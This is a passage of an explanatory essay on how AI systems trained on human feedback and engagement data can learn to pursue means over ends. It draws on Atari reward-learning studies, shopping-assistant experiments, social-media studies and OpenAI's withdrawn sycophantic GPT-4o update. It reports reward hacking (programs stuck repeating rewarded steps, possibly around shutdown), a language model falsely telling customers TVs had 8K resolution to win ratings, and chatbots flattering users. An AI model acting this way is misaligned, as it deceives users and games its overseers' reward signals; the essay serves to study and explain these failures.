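Marklund and colleagues offer a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder as a more realistic case. Human therapists may ask a patient to wait a minute before washing his hands, and then to wait longer and longer. A reward model fitted to choices between therapists' transcripts would probably give some reward for getting the patient through one minute. The AI could then earn more reward from a patient who never gets past one minute, since he can provide it at every session, than from a cured patient, who stops coming. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but the model might also reward other means that nobody had thought to check. They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. If people want a program to switch itself off and its reward model rewards steps in that direction, the program may stay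 on to keep repeating them.

### Stuck on the ladder

Something similar had already happened in video games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained programs on nine games by combining recordings of human players with up to 6,800 comparisons of clips, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long. In seven of the games, this method did better than only imitating the human players.

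In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues report that a program trained on the learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits both of their conditions, because the program can stand on the ladder indefinitely but can collect the reward for finishing the level only once, since finishing ends the game. In *Private Eye*, a program moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it did jump but missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward also gave points for nearly catching the suspect, which is a different error.

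These cases show that a learned reward can make a program stop at a means, but they are weak evidence that human foresight was the cause. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program rather than a person compared the clips, using the game's real score and without looking ahead. If the ladder case came from one of those experiments, a more likely explanation is that clips in which the player gets the key also show the ladder. The comparison shows that a clip earned points but not which of its 25 steps earned them, so the reward model may have spread the credit over all of them.

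Ibarz and colleagues hired people for some of their experiments and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Christiano and colleagues had given the same instruction in earlier experiments, yet Marklund and Van Roy interpret the results as showing that the learned rewards reflected what people expected to happen next.

### Praise for progress

People also look ahead when they teach by reward and punishment. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Mark Ho and colleagues found that people often use rewards to show how good an action is, rather than how good its immediate result is. Someone teaching a dog to go to its basket might say "good dog" at each step towards it, to show the dog that it is going the right way. But a dog that only wanted praise could keep stepping back and approaching again. Ho and colleagues showed that a program that treats such signals as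 ordinary rewards can similarly learn to remain in states that have no real reward.

Potential-based shaping would prevent this, which suggests that some ways of looking ahead are less dangerous than others. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, examined what happens when people judge by regret and a program assumes partial return. The program then learns the optimal advantage of each action,

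A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

where Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and doing everything right afterwards. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages.

If the program learns these advantages exactly, it can treat them as rewards without harm. Its total reward can never exceed zero, and it reaches zero only by taking a best action at every step. In the three-state example, moving on always has an advantage of 0, while staying in the middle has an advantage of −1.19, so the program moves on.

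Advantage and value can lead to such different behaviour even when they fit the same answers. In a task without chance, where both clips start from the same state and people know how the task works, regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices. What the program learns then depends partly on what its reward model can express. A model that scores actions can penalise staying in the middle, but one that scores only states must give the middle the same score whether the program has just arrived or has been there for an hour. Ibarz and colleagues' reward model took the screen as input, but not the action, which may have made it harder to penalise standing still on a ladder.

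Small errors can undo the guarantee. Comparing clips of equal length cannot show whether the program has added the same amount to every step, because the additions cancel out. In a task that ends at the goal, a program that loses 1 point per step will hurry there, while one that gains 1 point per step will avoid it. If the learned advantages around some loop are slightly too high and add up to more than zero, a program that does not discount later rewards will circle forever. If every loop totals less than zero, it will end the task even when it should carry on.

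Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. They compared programs that treated the learned advantage as a reward with programs that simply took the action with the highest advantage at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the totals around loops correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Adding examples in which the task had already ended and nothing more could be earned reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Knox and colleagues conclude that confusing advantage with reward is not ruinous on average, but they warn against relying on it.

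The learned advantage also speeds up learning, as shaping does. In 100 simulated tasks, programs learned faster from it than from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues found that human comparisons sometimes led to better performance than the game's or simulator's own reward, and suggested that the comparisons might have provided better shaping.

Chatbots have partly avoided the problem because of how companies train them. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of ChatGPT and similar systems fitted reward models to single replies, then trained the chatbot to give the best reply each time without adding up scores over the rest of the conversation. Looking only one step ahead works surprisingly well with a fitted value. In the three-state example, a program that looked one step ahead would leave the middle, because 19.8 is more than 18.6. A system could still get stuck if developers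 add up learned rewards over many turns, as they might when training it to pursue a result over a whole conversation.

### Changing how people answer

Better models of choice are one remedy, but they are harder to use. Fitting a reward with the regret model requires estimating the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward function. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good behaviour, which is least likely in the difficult tasks where they most need help. Bootstrapped return drops that assumption but requires learning what people expect as well as what they want.

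Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), kept the preference models and tried to make people's answers fit them. Using the delivery game, they first showed groups of about 40 people each clip's partial return or regret. This moved people's answers towards whichever measure they saw, and the program learned better rewards from those answers. But researchers can calculate either measure only if they already know the true reward, so this method could not be used in practice.

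Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then taught people to calculate partial return or regret, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training changed people's answers in the delivery game. When people moved on to judging clips from a different game, about a spaceship, only the training in partial return still had an effect. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Also, untrained people's answers were already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

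The easiest method was to change the question. One group said which path had "better immediate outcomes", another said which reflected "better decision-making", and a control group said which they preferred. Each group had only nine people. The question about immediate outcomes moved answers slightly towards partial return, and the effect of the question about decision-making was too small to distinguish from chance. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to make people think about expected outcomes mainly made them judge by the quality of decisions instead.

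Asking about immediate outcomes is the most promising of these methods for telling ends from means, because it tells people to ignore what the behaviour might lead to. But people seem to find this difficult. In the spaceship game, even the answers of people trained to judge by partial return fitted that model less well than untrained people's answers fitted the regret model. In the delivery game, the answers of people trained in partial return produced poor reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what partial return can reveal, such as its failure to detect an amount added to every step.

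They also suggest asking people to compare outcomes and to compare decisions. People will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but also that it is better not to buy a ticket. A program given both answers could learn that people want the prize but think buying a ticket is a bad way to get it.

### Rating the advice after the purchase

A further problem arises when the program can influence people's expectations. A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant about televisions rates its advice partly by how much she expects to like the one it recommended. The assistant can therefore earn a higher rating either by finding her a better television or by making her believe that a bad one is good.

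Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two fairly small language models from Meta. The models advised simulated customers on which of three products to buy. They could see each product's features, but the customers could not. A larger language model played the customers and compared the conversations, providing 10,000 comparisons for training in each kind of task. Liang and colleagues also scored each customer's actual outcome: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

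When the simulated customers rated the conversation right after it ended, their satisfaction rose during training while their real results got worse. One model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. Liang and colleagues then changed only when the customers gave their ratings. The customer first decided what to buy, then a language model simulated what happened next, such as the customer finding out that the picture was not 8K, and only then did the customer give a rating. Models trained on these later ratings became more truthful, and customers' real results improved.

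Two hundred people then tried out the trained versions of Llama-3-8B, with shopping requirements that the researchers gave them:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
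| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally before they learned what they had bought, so no reward model could have distinguished the good advice from the bad using those ratings alone.

Simulated outcomes can help even if they are not perfectly accurate. The model that produces them is not given the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. If the simulation is wrong about televisions, the assistant may learn to recommend the wrong one, but it has no incentive to lie about the one it recommends.

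The method works best when the important consequences come quickly and are easy to check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events would need more elaborate simulations. Their experiments also gave people a requirement and treated meeting it as the goal, so the results could not show why someone would have that requirement. A real customer may want an 8K television for the picture, or because she hopes her grown-up children will visit to watch films on it. If they still haven't visited a year later, she may rate the assistant poorly, even though the picture is what it promised. If the assistant had asked why she wanted the television, it might have suggested inviting them to dinner.

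## What recommender systems and chatbots learn from their users

Liang and colleagues could determine how each television purchase turned out because they had designed the televisions. Companies with millions of users seldom find out how their users' choices turn out. They train their systems on what they can record, such as clicks, minutes spent and thumbs-up ratings. A person may click on something because she wants it for its own sake, because she hopes it will lead to something else, or out of habit.

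### The bowl of crisps

If a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, the host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of how people use online platforms.

In the model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, and it gets something out of each post until it has had enough. After each post, it still wants more with probability q. A post is worth v to it on average, and the time spent on a post would have been worth W elsewhere. The impulsive side reacts faster. With probability p, it moves on to the next post before the reflective side can decide to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.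 On average,

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user wants to see. The second covers those she sees only because she couldn't stop. Here are some invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1:

| | q | p | Posts per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
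| More interesting feed | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish feed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish feed | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell the second feed from the third. In the last row, the user would lose more from the posts she can't resist than she would gain from the others, so she stays away. This could explain why people who spend hours a day on a platform sometimes suddenly delete their accounts.

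Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so their result does not depend on greed. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder people's feeds would make the same mistake if she had only the same data. Longer visits can still mean happier users, up to a point, if funnier posts are both harder to put down and more worth seeing.

The model equates what the user really wants with what their reflective side prefers. But the reflective side may prefer a means over something the user enjoys for its own sake, as in Alice's morning plan to eat vegetables.

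### What Twitter's users wanted to see

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) chose posts for its users by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Two months earlier, Milli, Carroll and colleagues had tested whether ranking by engagement gave people what they said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded and hid the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

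Tweets from the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also made readers feel angrier, though slightly happier. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like those in each feed. Overall, people preferred the engagement-based feed's tweets only slightly (by 0.06 standard deviations), and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed's (by 0.18).

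Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, which would suggest that they preferred it. But when asked, people expressed hardly any preference for it, and they liked its political tweets less. A user who replies to an infuriating tweet may only want to correct it, yet her reply would lead Twitter's system to show her more tweets like it.

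Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each reader from the ten tweets she had rated most highly. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards her own side. Hostility towards the other side was about the same in both feeds. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore leave them hearing mostly from people who agree with them.

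Whether that is a fault depends partly on why someone reads about politics. A man who reads political tweets for entertainment may be happy with a feed that agrees with him. If he reads them to understand an election, the same feed may fail him even if he approved every tweet in it. The survey asked people whether they wanted more tweets like each one, but not why.

The third feed chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been rare. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that broke ties between equally popular tweets by how hostile they were to the other side. This version showed people much less hostility without showing them more of their own side. But it relies on the researchers' view that hostility is bad, as well as on what users said.

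### Leaving Facebook and limiting screen time

The time people spend on a platform does not reliably show how much happier it makes them, since people in experiments have felt slightly better after leaving. In a study published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, report that this raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 54th percentile. In two large experiments before the 2020 American election, people who left for six weeks felt better than people who left for one, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*).

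Yet according to the American Economic Association, participants in the first study asked for $180 on average to give up Facebook for a month, and many said they missed it. After a month away, they valued it only $14 to $18 less. They may not have noticed the small improvement in how they felt. They may also have wanted something from Facebook besides feeling good, such as news of their friends. The experiment shows that people can value a product highly even if it slightly lowers their well-being, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

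Some use exceeds what people intend. In 2020 Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. The payments did not undermine the behavior they rewarded, as Deci's payments for solving puzzles did.

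Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Although they weren't paid to use it, 89 percent did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for another three weeks. Someone who only wanted to use her phone less could do that for free, so people who pay for a limit presumably expect to break their own resolutions.

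Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use the apps 31 percent less if they had no problems with self-control. The effect varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Allcott and colleagues still think people get a lot of value from social media overall.

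On this estimate, people would choose the other 69 percent of their use even with perfect self-control. But they may choose much of it as a means. For example, a woman may check Facebook every day only because her running club announces its meetings there.

### Paying to be rid of TikTok

People may also use a platform because everyone around them does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked each student how much money she would want for deactivating her account for four weeks while other people kept theirs. Next they asked how much she would want if the researchers had also offered the other participants at her university money to leave. Finally, they asked whether she would pay, or want payment, for all the participants, including her, to lose their accounts together.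 The questions had real money at stake, and the researchers said they would carry out the joint deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at her university.

These are the average answers of students who used each platform:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would want $55 | Would want $47 |
| Leaving when others have had an offer to leave | Would want $39 | Would want $37 |
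| All participants leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A student who matches the TikTok averages would lose TikTok whether she left alone or with everyone else on campus. The main difference is whether the others are still there without her, and avoiding that is worth $55 + $24 = $79 to her. Compared with nobody on campus having TikTok, she is $24 worse off now and would be $79 worse off if she left alone, so she keeps using it.

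Suppose a TikTok user would pay to have everyone, herself included, lose the platform. Her demand for TikTok is instrumental, because she uses it to avoid being left out. If she wanted to watch the videos for their own sake, she would have no reason to pay to lose them. She may enjoy some of them, but not enough to outweigh TikTok's drawbacks for her. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They found that 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would rather have everyone lose the platform, themselves included, than keep it.

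The second row of the table fits this explanation less well. If students used TikTok only to avoid being left out, they should want much less than $39 to leave once others were leaving too. They may have expected many of the other students to refuse the money, and their friends elsewhere would still have been on TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues also point to evidence that people can enjoy having something that others lack.

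Students' explanations partly support the idea of a trap. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked users who wished a platform gone why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 percent of Instagram users but only 40 percent of TikTok users, although students would pay more to lose TikTok than Instagram. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. The size of the trap is also uncertain. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60 percent would rather lose it together for four weeks.

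Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students just liked the idea of getting everyone off their phones. Students wanted to keep the map apps even when everyone would lose them together.

A platform's usual experiments would not reveal such a trap. In an A/B test, a company gives two random groups of users different versions of its product and compares what they do. A student who tries a version without some feature knows that her friends still have it, just as the students who wanted $55 to leave TikTok knew that others would stay. To learn that students would pay $24 to be rid of the app, the company would have to ask about, or arrange, a change for a whole group of friends.

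### The update that flattered people

Chatbot companies can ask users directly whether they approve of each answer by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model widely used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

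OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. For the sycophantic update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not measure how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

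OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her business plan is brilliant, and she clicks thumbs-up. If she enjoys praise for its own sake, she got what she wanted. But she may be deciding whether to leave her job, and the praise may have pleased her only because she believed it. A reward model trained on her click would learn to score such praise highly in either case.

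*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives more direct evidence that people reward flattery. In an experiment, people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Some of them may have been in the right, but the sycophantic version was less helpful to anyone who wanted to make peace, even though it got higher ratings.

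### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

One conversation also can't show how people will feel about a chatbot after a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking", and each participant talked to one of them. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the less relationship-seeking ones were cold and formal.

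The researchers measured liking by asking people to rate each conversation. After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the formal ones more engaging. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

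Wanting changed in a different way. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It increased over the month for all versions, but faster for the relationship-seeking ones, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions also became more interested in having AI companions in the future.

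Growing attachment isn't necessarily a bad sign when excitement fades, since people can become closer to an old friend while finding him less exciting. Kirk and colleagues point out that such friendships normally deepen, whereas participants in their study felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on. Still, sadness at the end of a conversation is only a rough measure of wanting, and it is quite different from the cue-driven pull that Berridge and Robinson studied in rats.

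Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's answers changed, and found that 23 percent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure is weak evidence by itself, since random ups and downs could put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible combinations. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one, and about one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics.

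After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. They improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded.

A company that trained a chatbot on ratings of single conversations would therefore tend to make it friendlier, and would overestimate how much people would like the result a month later. In this trial, also tracking who wanted to come back would have reinforced that tendency, because people's wish for more AI companionship favoured the friendlier versions too. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, by contrast, wanting to come back is a better signal than ratings of single conversations, because a person's reflective side decides when to open the app.

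### Weeks and months of use

Other trials suggest that the effects depend on the chatbot and on how people use it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, people became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with others. Everyone in the trial was asked to use the chatbot, so both changes could have come from something else, such as the season.

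Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for people's starting levels of each. But the researchers did not assign people to longer or shorter use. Someone whose partner has just moved out may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more for that reason.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has the same difficulty over a longer period. It followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower well-being and to spend less time with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the researchers corrected for the dropout statistically. They could not rule out that people turned to the characters because their lives were getting worse.

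Random assignment gives firmer evidence about sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 sessions. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding. A system that later learned from these users might conclude that they preferred chatbots to people, even though an earlier chatbot had helped produce that preference.

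Chatbots can also do people good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app for students. Students who had the app felt more positive than those who didn't, and their loneliness fell faster over the semester. Flourish was designed to improve well-being, whereas Kirk and colleagues tested a general-purpose model whose friendliness they varied.

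### What companies measure besides approval

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test new models for sycophancy before release. It also promised to hold back a model if its behaviour seemed wrong, even if users liked it in trials. Fang and colleagues, some of whom were OpenAI researchers, also measured loneliness and emotional dependence in their study.

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some used a version that had a record of their earlier conversations, some used one that had a summary of their answers to a questionnaire, and some used one that had no information about them. The researchers measured how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they told it and whether they regretted telling it. To test whether people relied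 on it too much, they had the chatbot suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People believed that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible uses.

Perceived closeness and usefulness changed mainly through continued use of the chatbot, and less through personalisation. Measures like these can reveal harms that thumbs-up ratings don't. But someone who feels close to a chatbot may value its company for its own sake, or may hope it will help her save her marriage. If her marriage failed anyway, she would be disappointed in the chatbot only in the second case, and five days is too short to find out.

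### The case for learning from behaviour

Companies have good reasons to rely on behaviour. They get a record of it from every user, whereas they rarely learn what people say they want, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. Behaviour is also hard to fake. A man may say in a survey that he wants documentaries and then watch cooking competitions every night, and a service that relied on his answer would serve him badly. A company that follows behaviour also doesn't have to impose its own idea of a good life. A designer who thought Facebook was a waste of time would have overlooked why its users wanted $180 to give it up.

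The first advantage is limited. In the example of the feeds, a million more visits of nine posts each would not show whether the user was interested or unable to stop. The second advantage is real, but sincere behaviour can still be a means to something else, as it is for the student who opens Instagram to avoid being left out.

The third advantage is the most important, but companies get only part of it because they have to choose which behaviour to count. A woman who sets a limit of 30 minutes a day on a video app and overrides it on most evenings makes conflicting choices, like the gym members who paid monthly and rarely went. The company decides which choice represents what she wants when it counts either the minutes she watches or the limit she set.

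Much of the best evidence against relying on engagement also comes from behaviour. Allcott and colleagues' participants set limits on their own phones, and Bursztyn and colleagues' students made choices with money at stake. These choices were more informative than ordinary use because the researchers had changed the situation. A chatbot company could do the same by giving a random group of willing users a less friendly version for a month, then letting them choose which version to keep. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that more of them would choose the less friendly version after a month than on the first day. The company could then ask those who switched back whether they had missed the friendliness itself or something they thought it helped them do.
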